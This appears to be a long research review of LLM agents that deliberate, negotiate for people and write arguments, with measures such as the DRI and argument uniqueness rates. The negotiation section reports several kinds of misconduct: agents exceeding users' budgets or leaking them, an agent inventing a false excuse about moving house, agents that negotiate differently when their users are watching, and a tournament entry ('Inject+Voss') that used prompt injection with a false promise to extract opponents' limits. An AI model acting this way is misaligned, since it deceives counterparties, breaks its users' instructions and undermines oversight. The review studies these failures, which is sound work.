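In all of these experiments, people did the discussing. Maurice Flechtner, a researcher in Zurich, removed them. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, he reports on 1,980 discussions between groups of five LLM agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents answered a survey, discussed the topic for two rounds, and answered the survey again. (In a third of the runs, they skipped the discussion, to show how much their answers changed anyway.)

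Flechtner measures procedure with AQuA, software that automates DQI-style scoring, and diversity by the average distance between members' survey answers. He measures the outcome with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which tests whether people who see an issue in similar ways also want similar things done about it.

To calculate the index, researchers have people rate statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, they work out how closely the ratings correlate and how closely the rankings correlate, and take the gap between the two correlations:

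DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Suppose two people largely agree about the heritage, traffic and cost issues raised by a new bridge, so that their ratings correlate at 0.7. If their rankings of the options correlate at only 0.1, the gap is 0.6 and the index for that pair is −0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can still score 1 if their rankings differ as much as their ratings do. The index therefore rises when people understand what they disagree about, even if they still disagree.

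| Measure | LLM groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure (AQuA, 0–4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Change in DRI | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

(The human figure for procedure comes from Europolis, a European deliberative poll. The others come from 407 members of the twelve assemblies. The change in DRI is for agents whose instructions spelled out how to deliberate well.)

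The agents were about as respectful as people and about as good at giving reasons, but their discussions did much less to make their conclusions consistent with their reasons. They did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner says the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated on a view they already shared.

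The difference in outcomes is less certain than the averages suggest, because the intervals around the two gains overlap. The interval for the agents' gain runs from just below zero to 0.08, and the one for the human gain runs from 0.03 to 0.20. The models date from about late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The experiment's design partly explains the lack of diversity. Most groups were five copies of one model, with the same instructions and randomness in their wording switched off. Groups that mixed models from different companies are a fairer test, and their diversity score was about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

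Flechtner also tried to create disagreement by giving agents personas based on the views of real assembly members. This raised diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but didn't improve the DRI. In the human assemblies, people's policy rankings converged more than their considerations did. With the personas, the considerations converged and the rankings hardly changed. Flechtner takes this as a sign that LLMs adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions.

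A simpler explanation is that the agents that refused to change their rankings were following instructions. Each agent was told to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, and its persona was supposed to describe which policies its holder would support. Anyone who sends an agent to represent them has to choose between one that must stick to its instructions, and so can't be persuaded, and one that can be persuaded but may give away something they care about.

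### The case for AI representatives

Several researchers have nevertheless proposed that AI agents represent people in collective decisions. *The Deliberative Deficit* lists proposals for digital representatives of individual citizens, including those by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), Novelli and colleagues (2025) and Low and colleagues (2026). Fulay and colleagues (2025) propose using AI to speak for perspectives that are missing from a discussion. Landemore, who defends democracy because it brings in many perspectives, and others argue that AI could extend the quality of small-group deliberation to the wider public.

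The best argument for such representatives is that they could speak for people who are absent. A citizens' assembly can seat perhaps a hundred people, and a public meeting attracts those with a free evening. A nurse who works nights and objects to a new bus route will usually have no say. An agent that had interviewed her could present her objection, answer questions about it and bring the best reply back to her. Agents could do this for every resident, at every meeting, for very little money. An agent could deliberate less well than she would and still be better than no representation.

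Flechtner's results don't refute this, because his agents had no individual to consult, and an agent can carry reasons in both directions without forming its own judgement. But the results count against letting the agents decide. Flechtner cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) that gave the DRI survey to 54 LLMs. Their average score was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for people who had deliberated on the same issues, though more than half of the models did about as well as the people.

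If her agent accepts a compromise, the nurse also has to learn why. Otherwise she has no more reason to support it than before, and neither does anyone else whose agent took part. A useful trial would show people what their agents had agreed to, then ask whether they accepted it and could explain the other side's reasons. It should compare these people with a group that deliberated in person and a group that had no representative.

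Flechtner would limit LLMs to supporting roles, such as summarising, translating, and prompting people about points they may have missed. This limit would rule out the agent that bargains on the nurse's behalf but might allow one that briefs her and passes on what she says.

### Whether it matters whom the AI serves

Whether the AI served the group or one person doesn't fully explain whether it helped. ArgumentBot served the whole group, yet people felt less well represented when it was there. The self-reflection chatbot talked to each person privately, and the whole group benefited. It asked people for reasons and supplied none, and leaving that work to them seems at least as important as whom it served. The football fans, by contrast, could get a finished rebuttal without thinking about the post they were answering.

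The comparison also depends on the measure. Møller and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the discussion and didn't count arguments, whereas Vuk and colleagues' main result is a count of arguments. Judged only by participants' impressions, ArgumentBot would look little better than the private tools. None of these studies made a direct comparison, which would give the same missing arguments either to one participant in private or to the whole group in public.

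There is still good reason to expect private help to do more damage in real disputes. The members of Møller and colleagues' groups had little reason to want to beat one another, so even their private assistants mostly helped the conversation. The football fans wanted to win, and they asked ChatGPT for different things.

Most of these discussions also took place between strangers who were paid to talk for a few minutes, would never meet again, and had nothing at stake in the result. Participants therefore never had to honour a concession that a chatbot wrote for them, and had no reason to speak up if they suspected that a reply was pasted. Colleagues or neighbours would have time to find out who means what they post, and might then stop reading some people's messages or agree on rules about AI. To test this, an experiment would have to follow the same group through several real decisions.

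## Negotiation studies: agents that bargain for people

In a negotiation, unlike in those discussions, people usually have to honour the concessions a chatbot makes for them, which can cost them money. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to bargain with many suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

In bargaining, unlike debate, the parties are trying to agree on terms and may already agree about all the facts, so they use reasons differently. "I need it by Friday" shows the other side what the speaker cares about, though it doesn't support any conclusion. "I can get one for less elsewhere" is a threat to leave, and it works as long as the other side believes it. Debaters lose nothing by giving their best reasons, but a buyer who honestly explains how much they want something may pay more for it.

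### Surplus and how to divide it

Suppose someone selling a second-hand piano will take no less than 400, and a buyer will pay no more than 600. These limits are their reservation prices. The difference, 200, is the surplus, their total gain if the sale goes ahead. At a price of 450, the buyer gains 150 and the seller gains 50. Each person's gain is the value they have claimed, and the total is the value they have created together.

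A better agent for the seller might get 540 for the same piano. That changes the split but not the total. To increase the total, the parties need something else to trade. Say the buyer would pay an extra 60 to have the piano this week, and early delivery would cost the seller 20. If they agree on early delivery at a price of 490, each is 20 better off than at 450.

| Outcome | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Total |
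|---|---|---|---|
| 450, normal delivery | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 540, normal delivery (better agent for the seller) | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| 490, delivery this week | 170 | 70 | 240 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade across issues logrolling. To make it, the buyer has to reveal that the date matters, and the seller then also learns that they could charge up to 60 for it.

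Besides getting a poor price, an agent can therefore fail its user by missing the trade over delivery, letting a good sale fall through, or agreeing to pay 620. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies agents that bargain over supply contracts, similarly distinguishes between creating value, transferring it to the other side, and destroying it. Its benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, game theory's prediction of how the parties would bargain if each made the best use of what they knew.

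### Whether stronger models win better terms

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 products from a list of electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared pairings on 39 negotiations in which every pairing they tested reached a deal. The table shows some of these pairings.

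| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount on retail price | Average payment compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | DeepSeek-R1 (strong) | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B (weak) | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Weak agents harmed sellers more than buyers, and the table understates the harm because it shows payments rather than profits. A seller with costs of 400 who gets 430 instead of 500 loses 14% of the price but 70% of the profit. When Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

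A stronger agent also helped in a market with real people and real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then Claude agents did all the bargaining over Slack without consulting them again. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

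Anthropic ran four versions of the market in total. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

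Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own models. However, the price estimates include only items that sold. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of its lead came from choosing whom to deal with, though that would still benefit the person it represented.

Other studies have mixed results on how much the choice of model matters. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) found substantial gaps between models across more than 110 negotiation tasks. But *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compared four LLMs with human negotiators, found that better models did not negotiate better. The LLMs tended to fix on one end of the range of possible deals regardless of their bargaining power, while people adapted. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), an experiment in which agents negotiated the sale of a used car, also found that better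 models made little difference.

Differences in who has the better model may explain some of this disagreement. If both parties to the piano sale upgrade their agents, they still have only 200 to divide, and neither gains an advantage. Zhu and colleagues and Anthropic measured what happens when only one side has the stronger agent, the situation that should worry a user.

### Whether people notice that their agent is weaker

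After the trading in Project Deal, participants saw and rated their results from all four runs before learning which models they had been given. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

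This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference at all, because with 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results before chance became an unlikely explanation. But it suggests that the disadvantage is easy to miss, especially since these people could compare several outcomes for the same belongings, while an ordinary user sees only one. The buyer who pays 540 for the piano has saved 60 and may be delighted, without any way to tell from the deal that the seller would have taken 400.

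If people don't notice that they are losing, they have no reason to switch agents, so competition will do little to correct the problem. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is a baseline service that would give everybody access to a reasonable agent. The other is a credential system that would let people restrict their agent to dealing with agents of similar ability. Credentials would help little when somebody has to deal with a particular landlord or employer.

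The same paper points out that agents could also reduce inequalities, particularly the power that online platforms have over their users. Someone who has never dared to haggle may do better with a mediocre agent than alone. A fair assessment of a weak agent should therefore compare its results with what its user would have achieved alone, as well as with those of the best agent available.

### How instructions and personality carry over

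Two people with the same model can still get very different results, because they give it different instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, a tournament organised mainly at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then took part in 180,098 negotiations, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental and job negotiations involved several issues, so the agents could create value by trading one against another.

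Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness). Warm agents claimed more value for themselves on average and created more in total because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents got better terms.

The piano sale shows how both can be true. An agent that gains 100 every time does better than one that gains 140 but closes only six sales in ten, since the second averages 84. One entry in the tournament, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" did much better. Its instructions were to build rapport first ("You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist") and then use whatever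 it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal.

The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have been better negotiators or better at writing instructions. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so the results don't show how warmth or ruthlessness would affect later dealings between the same parties. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will keep negotiating even if the other side is rude.

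Imas and colleagues studied the people who wrote the instructions. Each participant wrote one strategy for an agent selling a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent buying it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had a $4,000 surplus to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a bigger bonus if their agents claimed more of the surplus. Because they all had the same goal, different goals couldn't explain differences in the results.

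Outcomes varied at least as much when agents did the bargaining as when people negotiated the same sale themselves, even though the agents all used the same technology. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who those people were. Numerical summaries of the instructions' text explained 63%, though such detailed summaries may also pick up chance patterns. Some of the demographic differences were the reverse of those between human negotiators, so an agent doesn't just copy its user's strengths and weaknesses as a negotiator.

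Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals, and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Someone who bargains well face to face might write poor instructions, and vice versa.

Project Deal seems to show the opposite. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining, while others wanted their agents to start with very low offers. Those who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. After accounting for that, aggressive instructions had no clear effect on sellers' prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

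The results may be compatible. Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, aggression, whereas a good strategy also includes limits, priorities and replies to likely offers. Claude also interviewed everyone and used the answers to set up their agents, so people didn't have to be good at writing instructions. If that is why the differences were small, a good interview could partly make up for differences in machine fluency.

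### Broken limits, leaked limits and bad deals

An agent can ignore even a clear instruction. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one of Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, in which a buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

Such errors were uncommon among the better models. Six of the nine exceeded the buyer's budget in 0.4–3.0% of cases and sold below cost in less than 2%. The other three, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, exceeded the budget in 4.8–11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 2.1–7.9%. These rates depend heavily on the test. In one of the five budget settings, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so the right choice was always to walk away. No model exceeded its budget when the budget was at least the retail price. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and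 newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

When the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price, some agents paid more than that price. Often the seller had asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent had answered. Its instructions said not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", and it may have decided that a direct question made this necessary.

Even agents that kept the secret tended to get smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across settings. An agent told to get the lowest price seems to treat any price within budget as good enough. A user could give it a limit below their real reservation price, but if the piano's buyer says 500 and the seller won't go below 520, an agent that follows the limit would turn down a deal the buyer would have wanted.

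Some agents gave up secrets because the other side tricked them. One tournament entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means sending text that an AI system mistakes for instructions. It asked opposing agents to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. A human seller would probably refuse such a request. Inject+Voss used the answers it got to push for better terms. The trick made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction.

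Much of AI's advantage in debates came from supplying more information than people could, but an agent that bargains has more reason to withhold information. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests this by giving agents sensitive facts about fictional users and penalizing them for disclosing those facts. It concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its user faithfully. A study that recorded only whether the parties made a deal would count an agent as successful even if it revealed the buyer's limit and then paid 599.

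Agents can also make bad choices before they start to haggle. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal is worth $22 to the customer, paying $11 at the right restaurant gives a utility of 11, while paying $9 at one without live music gives −9.

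When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible total utility. But when the agents had to search for themselves, longer lists of results led to worse choices. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, even though one of the main attractions of an agent is that it can compare far more offers than a person would. They also favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10–30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

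An agent can follow its instructions and still make a bad deal if the user never mentioned something important. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews with users had lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could step in once trading began. Having the user present could help, but *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) is, as its title indicates, about agents that negotiate differently when their users are present. Tests of agents bargaining alone may therefore not predict how they behave under supervision.

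### Coaching people to negotiate

An AI system can also help someone prepare to bargain for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several parties. Someone with a coach still has to decide what to offer and when to stop.

The tournament's overall winner, "NegoMate", suggests how a coach could help. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away. Textbooks have long recommended this preparation, but few people have the patience to do it every time. A coach could ask the piano's buyer about these things and learn that the delivery date matters to them. Because the buyer would be present, they could also catch mistakes, such as bargaining for a piano when they already own one.

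There is less evidence that coaching works. *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations* (Voo, 2025) describes an experiment with 43 people that compared AI as a replacement for a negotiator, as a supportive assistant and as an assistant that undermined its user. The replacement reached agreement most often, in 95.7% of cases, and the undermining assistant significantly reduced success. But the study is small, and an agent can reach agreement every time by giving way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that champion debaters gained little from two sessions of coaching against an AI. This is a guess, but negotiators might gain more, because preparation doesn't slow them down at the table.

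It is also unclear whether AI bargains better than the person it would be coaching. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs and humans did about equally well overall in the games it studied. Agents built on explicit probability calculations did best, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

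### Trust when an agent wrote the messages

None of these experiments let two people negotiate and then told one of them that an agent had written the other's messages. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing trust. They had 290 people deal with AI hiring agents or with AI sellers that might conceal information, and studied how people's personalities and the AI's design affected the result. But these participants dealt with an AI from the start and had no human counterpart to feel deceived by.

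Finding out that an agent wrote the other side's messages probably matters more when a person has relied on something they can't check. If two strangers have agreed on a price and can inspect the goods, it makes little difference who wrote the messages. But a person who says "450 is the most I can afford" gives the seller some evidence about their finances, and lying about it may make them uncomfortable. An agent can write the same sentence whatever its user can afford. A person bargaining with an agent like "Therapist 2.0" may also have talked freely about their needs because someone seemed to care about them.

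Everyone in Project Deal knew that agents were writing the messages, so this kind of discovery couldn't upset anyone. But one agent, while arranging for two colleagues to spend a day with a dog, apologised for a slow reply and invented an excuse, saying that life had been busy since moving into a new place. The colleagues could laugh about it, but a seller who had taken 50 off the price of the piano to help somebody furnish a new home would have good reason to feel cheated.

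## Text comparisons: whether AI arguments are all alike

If a chatbot gives everyone in a public debate the same argument, people are less likely to raise the argument the group needs. To find out how similar AI arguments are, researchers compare texts that people and LLMs wrote on the same questions.

In the most detailed comparison, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, used 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series that invited several people to answer the same question. They added 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review. Five LLMs (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions, with three kinds of instructions:

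- The question alone.
- The question and a request for a set of essays that differ from one another as widely as possible.
- The question and a sketch of one human contributor, giving their main argument, background and tone. This is the closest to how a proxy works.

### Counting unique arguments

Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, identified each essay's main argument (its overall claim) and sub-arguments (the supporting reasons and evidence). It then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match, and an argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group.

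An argument is more likely to have a match in a large group than in a small one, so Kim and colleagues compare groups at the same sample size. Their unique rate is the share of arguments that would have no match in a random sample of m arguments from the group:

U_m = (1/n) × Σ [C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)]

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the rest of the sample contains no match for argument i.

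Suppose a group has five arguments, of which three match one another and two match none of the others. In a sample of three, an argument can appear with any of six pairs drawn from the other four. For each of the three matching arguments, only one of those pairs contains neither of its matches, so its chance of being unique is 1/6. The two unmatched arguments are always unique. The rate of unique arguments is therefore (3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.5. A sample of five includes all the arguments, so only the two unmatched ones are unique and the rate is 0.4.

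The labels seem reliable enough for this purpose. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand as matching or not. The LLM's labels agreed with each researcher's 93% of the time, and the two researchers' labels agreed with each other 90% of the time.

### What people and models wrote

The table compares human essays with essays by LLMs that were given only the question.

| Measure | Human essays | LLM essays |
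|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique sub-arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique sub-arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Essays taking a strong stance, New York Times | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Supporting paragraphs followed by a proposal, New York Times | 12.3% | 29.4% |

(The figures for stance cover only debates with two clear sides.)

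One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others argued that Americans don't wash their hands enough, that standards of hygiene vary between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred. Such overlap between models and humans was typical, as 77% of the models' main arguments in the New York Times debates matched at least one human's.

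The 3.4% figure probably overstates how similar five users would find the models' arguments. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the main-argument comparison used one representative argument from each model, which leaves out its less typical answers. The human figure probably exaggerates how much people differ, because an editor who invites five people to debate a question will try to find five who disagree, and they will repeat one another less than, say, five neighbours writing about a new road.

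The comparison of sub-arguments partly avoids this problem. It covers 16 New York Times debates in which at least three people and all five models defended the same main argument, and the people supported it with more varied sub-arguments than the models did. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a match. If only equivalent sub-arguments count, 94.9% of the human ones are unique, compared with 60.6% of the models'. The models' reasons overlapped heavily, but most weren't restatements of one another.

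The models' reasons also tended to rely on abstract concepts, unnamed research and hedged recommendations, whereas people more often cited a particular case or measure. On cybersecurity, one person wrote that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patches, while a model wrote that security failures create "significant externalities". An opponent can check whether patching would have stopped a given breach, but it is hard to know what evidence would count against the claim about externalities.

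LLM essays on opposite sides of a question also shared more of their sub-arguments than people's essays did (12.7% compared with 6.5%). In a debate about doping in sport, one LLM essay argued for legalisation because drug tests favour rich athletes who can hide what they take, while another argued against it because rich athletes could buy better drugs. Opponents who both use chatbots may therefore find it easier to agree on a premise, although a premise that fits both conclusions does little to help them decide which is right.

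The results on structure are less certain. LLM essays were more likely to open with a thesis, support it and finish with a proposal, while people spent longer developing their support. These results depend on labels for what each paragraph does in the argument, which exactly matched the researchers' agreed labels only 51% of the time. The two researchers had matched each other only 54% of the time.

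The models may also have seen the human essays in training. Kim and colleagues checked for this using the six most recent Boston Review forums, which at least one of the models couldn't have seen. The unique rate for main arguments was 84.0% for people and 35.6% for models. This gap is smaller but still large, though six forums is a very small sample.

### Asking a chatbot for variety

Asking a model for different essays worked well if the only aim was variety. The share of a model's main arguments that were unique within its set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, which was higher than the human rate.

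The models missed some of the arguments people made. Each model covered 50–55% of the distinct main human arguments in a debate, and all five together covered 73.9%. Their combined coverage was 98.1% for arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% for those that one person had made. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, for example, none of the models produced one contributor's argument for raising entrance fees to reduce crowds and pay for overdue maintenance.

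A single model that wrote as many essays as there were human contributors to a debate covered at least half of the distinct human arguments. Kim and colleagues correctly describe this as only a partial recovery of human variety, but people wouldn't necessarily do better. Among the contributors to a debate, 61.9% of main arguments are unique, so about 38% match another contributor's. By this measure, the model's essays included a contributor's argument more often than the other contributors' essays did. This is partly because the editors chose people who disagreed, and a fair test would need a second group of human writers for each debate.

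An argument can be worthwhile even if none of about five essayists made it. When asked whether restaurants should put salt shakers on tables, three of the five models argued for removing them to reduce sodium intake. None of the six human writers mentioned this, but it is an obvious point to consider.

Giving the models a person's position helped much less. When all five wrote on behalf of the same contributor, only 6.8% of their sub-arguments were unique. When one model wrote on behalf of different contributors to a debate, the average was 18.4%, less than half the human rate of 41.0%. The contributors in this test shared a main argument, so some overlap was to be expected, but their own reasons for it were more varied.

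The sketches also did little to help the models find the contributors' own reasons. With the sketches, 44–47% of a contributor's sub-arguments, depending on the model, matched something in the essays the model wrote for that debate, compared with 37–44% when the model had only the question. So a user who tells a chatbot what they think but not why will probably get a case built largely on other reasons. Kim and colleagues didn't test the obvious remedy, which is for users to supply their own reasons.

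### Evaluators that prefer common arguments

Kim and colleagues also tested six automatic evaluators. Some were LLMs acting as judges, and others were reward models, which predict people's preferences between two answers and help developers train LLMs. All six tended to rate an essay higher if another essay in the debate shared its main argument. They typically did so in 60–75% of debates, although one of the twelve comparisons wasn't statistically significant. The pattern also held for one judge that scored essays on Wachsmuth and colleagues' dimensions of argument quality.

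When a human essay and an LLM essay had the same main argument, five of the six evaluators preferred the LLM essay in at least 89% of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, had no clear preference.

If developers train models on such scores, the models could learn to choose common arguments. Researchers who use LLM judges could also conclude that chatbots improve people's arguments when part of the improvement is that the arguments became more conventional. However, arguments may be common because they are good, and these tests can't show whether the judges favor them for being common or for being good. The tests also involved no human readers, so they don't show that an audience would miss the rarer arguments.

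Separate evidence suggests that training narrows what models recommend. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared eight families of open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text-continuation system into an assistant. They asked the models for the best solution to the climate crisis in one sentence. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for smaller models without post-training. Political and social approaches became rarer, as did alternatives to the current economic system. On poverty, the models recommended retraining workers and universal basic income more often, and reforming landlordship and pensions less often.

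These results may exaggerate the narrowing in a full essay, because asking for the single best solution in one sentence leaves little room for anything but a model's first choice. But the missing solutions were of particular kinds, so people who favour those kinds would find a chatbot less useful for developing their case. The results don't show that the missing solutions were better. When some newer models were asked to brainstorm before answering, a few of the rarer proposals returned, though political and economic ones remained scarce.

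### Similarity across models, languages and countries

The best-known claim that models produce similar ideas comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which covered more than 70 models and found that different ones often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. It scored how similar whole answers were in meaning and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that this standard is too easy to meet. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if they express different ideas. Among pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20–32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In that data, 90.2% of the metaphors for time involved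 a river, but people have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, and the original study had no human answers for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for instance by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

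In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide the missing human comparison by giving 23 open models 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. The average similarity was 0.657 between two people's answers, 0.750 between two models' answers and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Because the volunteers weren't chosen to disagree, these results are a useful check on the newspaper essays. Using a second model instead of asking the same one again closed about half the gap in similarity between one model's answers and two people's, so a group whose members use different chatbots should hear somewhat more varied arguments than a group that shares one.

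The models' texts were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. That exception isn't very encouraging, because some of the smallest models produced incoherent text in Basque, which raises the score for variety.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) broke 1.7 million answers by 27 models into separate claims about 155 topics. In most model families, newer versions produced a wider range of claims. GPT-5, the most varied model, produced the equivalent of 2,621 equally common claims per topic, compared with 3,110 in up to 40 pages from a Google search. Models produced more varied claims when given search results to draw on, and smaller models tended to produce more varied claims than larger ones.

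The gaps vary by country. Wright and colleagues asked models in English about figures and events from eight countries. For five of the countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse wasn't clearly true for any country. In a dispute about local history, a chatbot's argument may therefore include what outsiders have written but omit what residents know. Style can shift in the same direction. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) cites an experiment in which autocomplete suggestions led Indian participants to adopt American writing patterns.

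### When people write with AI

All of these comparisons use unedited model output, which isn't necessarily what people post. People's own contributions can make the writing much more varied. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays written entirely by AI had a variety score of 0.065, while the four groups of participants, including one without AI and one with an ordinary chatbot, scored between 0.179 and 0.188. The group without AI scored near the bottom of that range, so access to an ordinary chatbot hadn't made participants' essays measurably more alike.

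Other experiments do find that AI makes writing more alike. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, an early assistant model, produced more similar essays than people who wrote alone, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026). *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as GPT-4 essays did, although this again compares human writing with unedited AI text.

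One likely reason for the disagreement is that people use AI at different stages. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that a collection of people's metaphors became less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people came up with the ideas and AI polished the wording. If the same is true of arguments, this supports the advice to write down one's own reasons before opening a chatbot.

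Polishing can make arguments more alike, however. When Abdulhai and colleagues had LLMs revise student essays about self-driving cars, the revisions moved towards a shared position in favour of the cars. The students had no chance to check the revisions, which may be why the result was worse than for the metaphors.

AI ideas can also increase variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI-generated ideas submitted a more varied set of their own than people in the control group. About 65% of the time, two ideas from the first group differed more from each other than two from the control group. The effect on variety may depend on whether people accept an AI idea as a draft or build on it.

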